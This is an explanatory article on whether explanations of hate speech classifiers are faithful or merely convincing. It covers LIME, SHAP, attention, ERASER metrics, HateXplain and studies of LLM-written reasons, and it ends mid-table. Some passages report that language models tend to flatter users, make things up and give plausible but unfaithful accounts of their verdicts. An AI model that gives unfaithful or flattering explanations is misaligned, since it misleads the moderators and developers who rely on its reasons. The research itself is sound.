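# Whether convincing explanations of hate speech classifiers lead people to trust wrong predictions

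## Classifier explanations and the difference between convincing and accurate

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels text as hateful or not. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run chatbots use classifiers to sort through far more writing than their staff could read. Some classifiers detect toxicity instead, a wider category that includes rude or disrespectful comments whether or not they attack a group. All of them produce false positives, where they label a harmless post hateful, and false negatives, where they label a hateful post harmless.

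People therefore check many of the flags, and researchers have built explanations to help them. Some are highlights, which mark the words that supposedly drove the prediction. Others are written explanations, one or more sentences on why the post is or is not hateful, usually produced by a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it). Researchers hope moderators will notice when the reason behind a flag is bad. But an explanation can look good while having little to do with what the classifier computed, and it may then lead the moderator to accept a mistake.

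### What classifiers return and who reads the explanations

Most classifiers return numbers and leave the decision to whoever installed them. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, among others. The scores can give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments, and let readers filter what they see. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

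Platforms flag a post when its score passes a threshold they choose. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three common arrangements. A human moderator may see the posts with their scores, or only the posts that score close to the threshold, or a site with little money may delete high-scoring posts without human review. The paper's 2024 tests of five commercial services show why platforms use human moderators. On a set of long reader comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones and missed 8.1% of the toxic ones, while Google's general-purpose service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. On a set of mostly implicit hate, with few slurs or obvious insults, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones.

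Newer classifiers are often language models that read the platform's rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an older classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the policy behind the labels, while gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the post together and returns a verdict with written reasoning that the developer can read. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes a lot of computing. Written reasons are far from universal among newer systems, though. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited several moderation models and found that Google's ShieldGemma returns only a probability, Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict with a hazard category, and the research model WildGuard returns a few yes-or-no flags.

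People want different things from explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to put it into use. Its example of trusting a model is a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. An explanation showed that the program relied on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. An engineer who sees this knows the program will fail elsewhere, whatever its test score. A moderator, or a user who wants to appeal, only needs to know whether a particular flag on a particular post is right.

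### How software picks the words to highlight

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the invented post "The gay couple next door are idiots about parking" a hate score of 0.90 and flags it. The post is rude to two people about their parking, and "gay" only identifies which neighbours the author means. Suppose also that the score falls to 0.80 without "idiots", to 0.25 without "gay", and to 0.05 without either. The flag then depends on "gay", because removing that word brings the score below the threshold, while removing "idiots" does not.

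In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, were over-sensitive to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". Hartmann and colleagues later found the same problem in commercial services. At four of the five they tested, "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to false positives on at least one dataset. In otherwise identical sentences, using "gay" instead of its majority-group counterpart raised the score by 0.24 on average.

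LIME, a popular highlighting method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, doesn't use the classifier's inner workings. It makes many copies of the post, typically thousands, deletes random words from each, and records the classifier's score for each copy. Then it fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. LIME highlights the few words with the largest amounts. For the parking post, copies with "gay" would score high and copies without it low, so "gay" should get the largest amount. The formula is an approximation, and where words interact strongly, it may fit badly even for copies close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

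SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaces LIME's rules of thumb with a calculation from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The words are the team and the score is the winnings. Each word gets the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the words could join the sentence. If only two words in the parking post matter, the sum is short:

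- "gay" adds 0.75 if it joins first (from 0.05 to 0.80) and 0.65 if it joins after "idiots" (from 0.25 to 0.90), an average of 0.70.
- "idiots" adds 0.20 if it joins first (from 0.05 to 0.25) and 0.10 if it joins after "gay" (from 0.80 to 0.90), an average of 0.15.

The two shares add up to 0.85, exactly the difference between the scores of the full post and the post without either word. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing the score has this property while also giving no credit to a missing word and never reducing a word's credit when its contribution grows.

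Computing the full sum quickly becomes impractical. Nine words have 512 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so in practice the software samples them. Even with sampling, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries to run SHAP on the services' mistakes alone, including two weeks of continuous requests for two of the services. A more basic problem is that both LIME and SHAP depend on scores for texts nobody would write, such as "couple next idiots parking", and a classifier may behave differently on such texts than on sentences.

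Gradient methods score words without deleting any. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the classifier's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives a value for every word. However, the effect of a small change can be a poor guide to what the whole word contributes, because a score near its maximum barely moves. Lundberg and Lee describe two related methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, that compare each word with a neutral reference value and carry the difference back layer by layer. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, which commercial services do not give to outside auditors.

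Many language models compute attention weights, which control how much information each word takes from the others. Software can colour the words by these weights without extra computation, and the result looks like an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) collects reasons to doubt that it is one, including work by other researchers who trained models to copy an original model's predictions while producing different attention maps. If two different maps can accompany the same predictions, it is hard to say that either map shows the reason for them.

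Other researchers build the highlight into the classifier. The system in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) has one component that selects a few words and another that predicts from those words alone, so the prediction cannot depend directly on anything outside the highlight. *UNIREX* (2021) trains the selecting component for accuracy, faithfulness and resemblance to the words people would pick. The highlight in such systems can still omit the word responsible for a prediction. The first component could select "idiots" because "gay" appeared nearby, and the second would then flag the post without seeing "gay". Jacovi and Goldberg sensibly treat built-in interpretability as a claim until someone tests it. The same caution applies to the shortcut of asking a language model which words it relied on. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human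 Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares such answers with human rationales, the words that human annotators marked as their reason for a label.

### How language models write reasons

There are several ways to produce written explanations. A developer can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. A language model can give a verdict and then, on request, a reason for it. Or the model can write out its reasoning before the verdict, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. For the parking post, any of these might produce "This post insults a couple in a protected group by calling them idiots." That explanation reads well, but none of these methods guarantees that the insult affected the verdict.

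The gap between convincing and accurate is clearest when a separate model generates the explanation, because that model is trained to sound like a person and may have no connection to the classifier's workings. The link could be closer when a single language model both classifies and explains, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. The model produces its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no record of how it reached the verdict. Asking for an explanation can change the verdict. Language models also tend to agree with the user and to make things up. Reasoning written before the verdict could at least influence it, but the order of the text does not show that it did.

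*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a good written reason is evidence only that a model can write good reasons. Its comparison with people is fair, since psychologists have secretly switched the outcome of a person's choice and then heard the person give convincing reasons for a choice they never made.

Chance and Chang collected written reasons from five systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (both from 2024), for their verdicts on posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. When the researchers added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the instructions, the systems repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. One unusual word from the instructions, "reclamatory", became the most characteristic term in the reasons for calling one slur *derogatory*. If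 the same phrases accompany both verdicts, a moderator learns little from them. Reasons from different systems were also very similar, even where the verdicts differed, with a mean score above 0.9 for every pair of systems. This is weaker evidence than the repeated wording, because short texts on the same subject tend to score high on the similarity measure anyway.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

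The usual terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from Jacovi and Goldberg, who took them from earlier work and argued that researchers kept confusing them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

In the parking post, a highlight on "idiots" is plausible because that is the only rude word, but it is unfaithful because the post would have been over the threshold without it. A highlight on "gay" is faithful but looks absurd as a reason to call the post hateful. That makes it useful, because a moderator who sees it has a good chance of overturning the flag. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation attached to it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the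 worst-case scenario" in that situation.

*UNIREX* sets out two ways researchers measure plausibility. They compute the overlap between a highlight and a human rationale, or they ask people whether the highlight makes sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues, using hate speech as their example, object that people give different and equally valid reasons for the same judgement, so overlap with one person's rationale may underrate a good explanation. Faithfulness needs a different kind of test because people cannot judge it by reading the explanation. They would have to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of the evaluation. Researchers instead use tests such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, because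 any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they propose asking whether a method is faithful *enough* for a given task.

Faithful explanations often fail to expose a classifier's mistakes. Suppose someone writes about being called a slur on a bus, quotes the slur, and asks why nobody spoke up. A classifier flags the post because of the slur. Highlighting that word is a faithful explanation, and it is also convincing, because moderators expect to find slurs in hate speech. But the classifier's error was to treat the quoted slur as an attack, and a highlight can't show that. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) is about this confusion between using a word and quoting it, which leads software to censor people who are arguing against hate.

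Reclaimed slurs cause the same problem. On 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned, Chance and Chang found that WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its designers built it for chatbot requests rather than social media posts. Across all the systems, agreement with the community majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Community members also disagree with one another, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses, so the right answer may be in dispute.

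A moderator can misread even a faithful highlight of the parking post. SHAP gave "gay" 0.70 and "idiots" 0.15, so a typical display would colour both words, "gay" more strongly. A moderator could easily read that as "an insult aimed at gay people" and uphold the flag, but the values only show how much each word raised the score, not whom the post insults. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this gap between what a highlight records and what a person reads into it. They conclude that plausibility is the wrong goal, since pursuing it amounts to persuading people of a prediction whether or not it is correct.

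### What a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, and gives a moderator an explanation for each flag. Say the moderator finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right flags and 85% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 convincing explanations of right flags and 17 of wrong ones. Of the 89 flags with a convincing explanation, 80.9% are right, barely more than the 80% of all flags that are right.

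If the explanations are convincing for only 30% of the wrong flags, there are still 72 convincing explanations of right flags but only 6 of wrong ones. The flag is then right in 72 of the 78 cases with a convincing explanation, or 92.3%.

| | Convincing for 85% of wrong flags | Convincing for 30% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags with a convincing explanation | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong flags with a convincing explanation | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
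| Chance that a flag is right, given a convincing explanation | 80.9% | 92.3% |
| Chance that a flag is right, given an unconvincing one | 72.7% (8 of 11) | 36.4% (8 of 22) |

The ratio between the rates of convincing explanations for right and wrong flags determines how much a convincing explanation changes the odds that a flag is right. Those odds start at 4 to 1. A convincing explanation multiplies them by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, in one case and by 0.90/0.30, or 3, in the other. If a redesign made 99% of explanations convincing for right and wrong flags alike, it would do very well in a satisfaction survey, but a flag with a convincing explanation would still have an 80% chance of being right.

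A moderator who upholds flags with convincing explanations and overturns the rest can make more mistakes than one who upholds every flag. If 80 of 100 flags are right, and the explanations are convincing for 90% of the right flags and 85% of the wrong ones, the first moderator makes 75 correct decisions (72 right flags upheld and 3 wrong ones overturned). Upholding every flag gives 80. If the explanations are convincing for only 30% of the wrong flags, the first moderator makes 86 correct decisions.

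Jacovi and Goldberg make a related argument with a deliberately absurd system that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works, yet users do better with them because highlighted punctuation signals an error. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that *any* correlation between plausibility and correctness will improve users' performance. That seems too broad. At 90% and 85%, plausibility and correctness are correlated, but even a flag with an unconvincing explanation is right 73% of the time, so the best policy is still to uphold it, and the explanation doesn't change the decision.

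How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly removing a post is three times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, upholding all 100 flags causes 60 units of harm (20 wrongful removals at 3 each). Following the explanations causes 59 in the 85% case and 26 in the 30% case, so even the weak explanation helps slightly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) builds a general theory along these lines, treating an explanation as a signal whose value is how much it can improve decisions.

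They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already draws every relevant fact from the post, because software computed the explanation from that same post and the prediction. An explanation can therefore help only by getting real, hurried people to notice information they already have. The 100-flag sum treats the explanation as the moderator's only evidence, but the moderator has the post too, and someone who reads the parking post carefully needs no highlight to see the mistake. The sum is most relevant to a moderator who is tired, rushed or unsure of the slang.

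Faithfulness affects the arithmetic only through the 85%. A faithful highlight is unconvincing when the classifier erred by using an irrelevant word, because it shows that word, but it stays convincing when the classifier misread a relevant word, as with the quoted slur. Both kinds of error are common. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 928 false positives from the five services by apparent cause. Neutral sentences containing an identity term made up between 6% and 27%, depending on the service. Slurs in posts that were not hateful made up between 5% and 23%, counter-speech between 6% and 9%, and reclaimed words up to 10%. These shares are rough because the coders used SHAP to decide on causes, so any errors in SHAP affect them too. Still, they suggest that faithful highlights could expose a fair number of bad flags but would leave many others looking as convincing as before.

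### Explanations that a reader can check

One reply is that faithfulness doesn't matter to a person judging a single post. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Its main example is a maze, where software answers that a route exists from entrance to exit and draws it. Finding the route might take a person a long time, but checking it takes seconds, and the check works however the software found the route. On this view, an explanation that allows this kind of check is good enough even if it is unfaithful. A printout of a large model's weights is faithful but no help, because the reader can't use it to check the answer.

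Fok and Weld are pessimistic about highlights on text. They describe a film review that praises the special effects early on but ends in disappointment. The software classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlight looks fine because the praise is there, but the prediction is wrong. To discover the error, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the work the highlight was supposed to save. Sometimes the explanation is bad but the prediction is right, and the reader either rejects a correct answer or has to work out the answer without its help.

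Highlighting the word "idiots" lets a moderator confirm that it is in the post, but not whether the post is hateful. A written explanation could help more. For example, a moderator can check the explanation "The insult is about parking; 'gay' only identifies the neighbours" by reading the post once. It would be just as useful if it came from a program that had no information about why the classifier flagged the post. The same is true of a note that a phrase is quoted from the message above, or that an innocent-looking number is a known code among extremists.

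This has limits because hate speech, unlike a maze, often has no right answer, or at least not one that everybody accepts. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed to some extent about 85% of comments. An explanation can help a moderator check relevant facts, such as who the target is and whether the author is quoting someone, but the moderator still has to judge. An explanation can also be factually true and support the wrong verdict, as in this example: "The post mentions a gay couple and calls them idiots."

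Herrewijnen and colleagues hold a position similar to Fok and Weld's. They want researchers to judge the reasons language models give by their actionability, meaning whether the reasons help people make better decisions and act on them. They think a decision-maker should treat such a reason as an argument to assess, and might do well to read arguments on both sides before deciding. But they also insist that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness complements faithfulness without replacing it.

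Those two claims are in tension. If the reason is only an argument, its merits don't depend on where it came from. The tension eases once we specify the action. A moderator deciding whether the parking post stays up is acting on the post, so a sound argument from any source is enough. A developer who wants to prevent the next such mistake is acting on the classifier, and needs the real cause. If the explanation attributes the mistake to the word "idiots", the developer will adjust how the classifier handles insults, and it will keep flagging posts that mention gay neighbours. Someone who appeals on the ground that the system discriminates also needs the real cause.

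### How experiments measure reliance

Experiments can test whether explanations help moderators, but the results depend heavily on how they measure reliance, which is how far people's decisions follow the classifier's prediction. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of decisions that match the prediction. Agreement alone is a poor measure because it counts following a correct prediction the same as following a wrong one, when explanations should increase the first and reduce the second. Following a wrong prediction is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance.

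Invented results for the same 100 flags show the problem. Here accuracy means the share of final decisions that are correct.

| | Upholds right flags | Upholds wrong flags | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% | 76% |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92% |
| Explanation B | 66 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 80% | 72% |

Both explanations raise agreement with the classifier from 72% to 80%. With explanation A, people catch more of the classifier's mistakes and accept more of its correct flags, while with explanation B they mostly accept more of its mistakes. Readers can't tell these outcomes apart if an experimenter reports only that explanations increased agreement.

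Accuracy is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Someone who upholds all 100 flags scores 80%, which beats the 76% people scored without an explanation, but catches none of the 20 errors. When a classifier is more accurate than the people who check it, anything that makes them defer to it more will raise their accuracy. Fok and Weld suspect that this accounts for some of the early studies in which explanations seemed to help. Measuring an explanation's effect therefore requires both accuracy and separate rates of agreement with right and wrong predictions. For hate speech, a "right" decision is one that matches a label that other raters might have disputed.

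Some experiments ask people for an answer both before and after they see the classifier's prediction, which allows finer measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separately measures how often people switch when they start out wrong and the system is right, and how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the system is wrong. These measures exclude cases where the person and the system make the same mistake from the start, so they would not show whether an explanation reassured people in that mistake.

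Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, deferring to the system is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be correct, given what the person could know. That is a fair point about whether to blame the person, but an experimenter who wants to know whether an explanation helped someone catch an error still has to count the errors people missed.

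Stated trust is how far people say they trust a system, which researchers measure with a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats it as an attitude, separate from behaviour. People can say they trust a classifier but constantly overrule it, or say they distrust it but uphold nearly every flag because they have more posts to review.

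## Computer tests of whether convincing highlights show what the classifier used

Software can test highlights on thousands of posts without anyone having to read the highlights. It measures plausibility by how much the highlights overlap with the words people marked as their reasons, and faithfulness by how the classifier's prediction changes when it deletes words.

### HateXplain and its human rationales

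Much of this work relies on a single dataset, *HateXplain*. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built it from 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. They found posts by searching for words from lists of abusive terms, and dropped those with links, pictures or videos. Three crowdworkers (people recruited online and paid per task) labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. If most chose hate speech or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label. These human rationales average between five and six words, and the posts average 23. Later experiments with human readers have reused the posts.

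Agreement on the labels was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was higher than in earlier hate speech datasets but still modest. A bigger limitation here is that nobody marked words in posts labelled normal. When a classifier wrongly flags one of these posts, there are no human-marked words to compare with its highlight, so the plausibility scores leave out the false positives that moderators most need to catch.

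Mathew and colleagues measure plausibility in three ways, and a higher score is better in each:

- Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words that are in both the highlight and the rationale by the number that are in either. Suppose a worker marks only "idiots" in the parking post, and the software highlights "gay" and "idiots". They share one word out of two, so the IOU is 0.5. HateXplain counts a match only above 0.5, so this is a miss.
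- Token F1 balances the share of highlighted words that the worker marked (here half) against the share of marked words that the software highlighted (here all of them). The result is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) tests whether the software gives higher values to marked words than to unmarked ones, so nobody has to decide how many words to highlight.

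A highlight on "idiots" alone would get a perfect score on all three, whatever the classifier had used.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two faithfulness measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let m(x) be the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted label for the full post x. Let r be the highlighted words and x∖r the post without them.

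comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the software deletes the highlighted words. A high value is good because it means the words mattered. Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when the software keeps only the highlighted words. A low value is good, despite the name. Zero means the highlighted words alone produce the same probability as the whole post, and a negative value means they produce a higher one.

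Take a new invented classifier that gives the parking post a hate score of 0.92.

| Highlight | Score without the word | Score with only the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| "gay" | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Both measures favour "gay". The highlight on "idiots" matches the worker's rationale perfectly and does badly on both.

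### What HateXplain found

Mathew and colleagues tested BERT and several older kinds of network, taking the five highest-valued words as the highlight. In their results, which are now mainly of historical interest, a classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its highlights. The most accurate classifier, a BERT model trained partly on the human rationales, labelled 69.8% of posts correctly, but its attention highlights had the worst sufficiency in the study, at 0.160. The best sufficiency, −0.082, came from LIME highlights of an older network that labelled only 62.7% of posts correctly.

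Deleting the five words lowered the classifier's probability by between 0.28 and 0.50 on average, so even the weakest highlights probably included words that affected the prediction. It is hard to tell how much the highlighted words mattered, because Mathew and colleagues give no score for deleting five words at random. They also print one antisemitic post for which BERT's highlight covered several of the words a human had marked, but BERT labeled the post offensive when the human label was hate speech.

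### How weakly the measures agree

If plausible highlights were usually faithful, classifiers with high overlap scores would also score well on tests that delete the highlighted words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the measures across about ten versions of BERT-type classifiers, using HateXplain and a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Besides the usual faithfulness measures, the study computed graded ones, which fade each word in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting it.

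| Measures compared | Sign if they agree | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOU and token F1 | + | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | − | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| AUPRC and graded comprehensiveness | + | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| AUPRC and graded sufficiency | − | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Comprehensiveness, usual and graded | + | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency, usual and graded | + | −0.46 | −0.21 |

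The two overlap measures agree with each other, as expected. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also agree, because they are negatively correlated and a good highlight scores high on the first and low on the second. Muscato and colleagues call this correlation a trade-off, which seems to be a mistake. But nothing in the table suggests that plausible highlights are more faithful. In the English data, classifiers whose highlights looked more human tended to have worse graded sufficiency. The most awkward result is in the last row, where two versions of the same measure tend to rank the classifiers in opposite orders.

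With ten data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Most of these correlations do not, so they are better read as a failure to find agreement than as proof of conflict. All the highlights came from attention weights, and other methods might give different results.

Disagreement among annotators makes the plausibility scores even less reliable. The average overlap between two people's rationales was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in the Portuguese data. HateXplain requires more than 0.5 for a match, so a highlight identical to one worker's rationale would often count as a miss when scored against another's. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, a classifier highlighted the same six words as the first annotator. The highlight's IOU is 1.0 with that annotator's rationale, 0.56 with the second's and 0.83 with the third's.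 The second annotator had also marked "idiot" and had called the post offensive rather than hateful.

Muscato and colleagues prefer to keep this variation in the training data instead of taking a majority vote, and they report that this generally helps, though not with every method. On HateXplain, one way of training on graded rationales raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681, while another lowered it to 0.474. A classifier trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IOU score, 0.557, so small differences in overlap probably mean very little.

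### Whether highlights reveal biased predictions

A highlight may still be useful if it exposes one kind of error. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether highlights reveal predictions that depend on which group a comment mentions. They replaced the identity word in each comment, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Then they checked whether the score changed more for comments where the highlight gave the identity word more weight. They tested 16 variants of highlighting methods on BERT, RoBERTa (a 2019 relative of BERT) and three small language models from 2024 and 2025.

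The results for race show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points and the correlation between the weight on the identity word and the effect of swapping it.

| Highlighting method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with bias | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete one word at a time) | 13.2 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
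| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.8 | 0.66 | 22.5 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Gradient size | 4.8 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (sampled SHAP) | 6.0 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| DecompX (tracks each word through the network) | 16.1 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |

For BERT, DecompX had the best comprehensiveness but was only middling at revealing bias, while the method that revealed bias best had almost the worst comprehensiveness. That method uses the same numbers as ordinary occlusion but ignores whether a word pushed the score up or down, so it can highlight words that worked against the prediction. Deleting those words raises the score. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores don't indicate which method will expose bias. They point out that the faithfulness tests cover all the words and delete them, while their bias test replaces one word.

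The best correlations are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well occlusion works. Occlusion deletes the identity word and the bias test swaps the same word for another, so some of the agreement comes from the similarity between the two methods. The correlations are also much lower for Qwen3-4B, the newer of the two models in the table. KernelSHAP does poorly on both models, which is a concern because audits often use SHAP.

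Asking a language model about its own bias worked worse. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its 4,000 predictions as biased, and swapping the identity word changed those 86 less than the others. It worked far better to simply flag the half of the predictions in which the gradient highlight gave the identity word the most weight. The average effect of a swap was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other.

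### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Deletion itself causes some of these disagreements. As with LIME and SHAP, a score may change only because the shortened text is strange. A classifier may also react differently depending on how researchers remove words. Mathew and colleagues delete them, Wang and colleagues replace them with a neutral marker, and the graded measures fade them.

Redundant words cause a different error. Suppose a post contains two insults and either is enough for a flag. The classifier scores the post 0.95 with both insults, 0.93 with one deleted and 0.10 with both deleted, and it scores either insult on its own 0.92. A highlight on one insult then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which is very poor, and a sufficiency of 0.03, which is very good. The classifier did use the highlighted word, but deleting it barely changes the score because the other insult is enough to keep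 it high.

Comprehensiveness depends on the classifier as well as the highlight. If a classifier is very sensitive to a few words, removing any highlight that includes them will cause a large drop, but if it uses the whole post, the drop will be small even when the highlight is accurate. The tests also favour methods that resemble them. The two forms of occlusion had the highest comprehensiveness of all the methods on Qwen3-4B, which is unsurprising because occlusion and the test both remove words and record the drop.

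Deletion is still useful. The gap between 0.07 and 0.72 in the parking example is too large for odd phrasing to explain. But many papers report differences of a few hundredths between methods as progress, and these could easily come from how the test removes words.

### Tests of written explanations

Deletion is harder to apply to written explanations, which need not quote the post. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, give each explanation the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

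- whether it states a verdict
- how much the probability of hate changes when software masks the words it quotes from the post
- whether it names a protected group
- whether the other elements fit together, which for a hateful verdict means that masking changes the probability by at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group

For the parking post, suppose an explanation calls the post hateful, quotes only "idiots" and names LGBT people as the target. If masking has the same effect as deletion, it scores (1 + 0.07 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.52. An explanation that quotes "gay" instead scores (1 + 0.72 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.93. The second explanation rightly scores higher because it quotes the word the classifier used, but it still defends a wrong flag. Hu and Lee intend this, because they want to judge how well a model justifies its own verdict, partly to find posts whose official label is debatable.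 A moderator would be wrong to take a high score as a sign that the flag was correct.

The formulas also work strangely for harmless verdicts. The second score is *higher* when masking the quoted words changes the probability little, yet the fourth requires the second to be below 0.3. An explanation can meet that requirement only by quoting nothing or by quoting words whose removal moves the probability by more than 0.7. To earn the fourth score, it must also name no group, so it loses the third. An explanation of a harmless verdict can therefore never score above 0.75 overall.

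Hu and Lee applied the measure to seven language models from 2023 and 2024 on English, Chinese and Korean data. On openly hateful posts, GPT-4o did best, while Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant words even though their accuracy was competitive. Three experienced annotators also checked 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and Hu and Lee report strong agreement with the automatic scores. However, the annotators had to judge, among other things, whether the quoted words influenced the prediction, which a reader can only guess.

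Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, question a language model about its reasons instead of editing the post. They argue that in many toxic texts no particular words carry the toxicity, and that meaningful edits are hard to produce. They first ask the model for a verdict with reasons, then ask whether the reasons are enough together. If the model called the text toxic, they also ask whether each reason is enough alone, and if it called the text harmless, they ask whether each reason is necessary.

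The study tested three Llama models and Ministral 8B, all from 2024, on five datasets. Llama 70B, the largest, gave the strongest reasons and confirmed its full list more than 90% of the time. But on HateXplain posts it scored only 0.115 out of 1 for treating each reason as enough for a toxic verdict. Llama 8B scored highest on that test, at 0.372, but often contradicted itself by labelling a reason as enough and then adding more. Ministral confirmed its own list as complete only three times in the whole study.

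These results are good evidence that the models' reasons were less sound than they seemed. It is less clear whether the ideal answers are right. A single insult may be enough to make a post toxic, but hate speech usually requires both an attack and a protected target, so a model that treated neither reason as enough alone would be correct about hate speech and still score badly. A model could also be consistent without being faithful, by giving the same false account of its verdict every time. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard to check their scores against.

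### Training classifiers to match human rationales

If highlights often differ from human rationales, one remedy is to train the classifier until they match. The developer adds a penalty for each difference, so that the training minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ sets how much the match counts. This plainly rewards plausibility. It improves faithfulness only if the classifier really starts to use the words people marked, and the developer could instead end up with a classifier that merely displays them.

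The results of Mathew and colleagues can help check whether convincing highlights show what the classifier used. The researchers trained two kinds of network with and without rationales, and made highlights from each using attention, which the rationale training adjusted directly, and LIME, which examines the classifier from outside.

| Network and highlight | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
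|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Older network, LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
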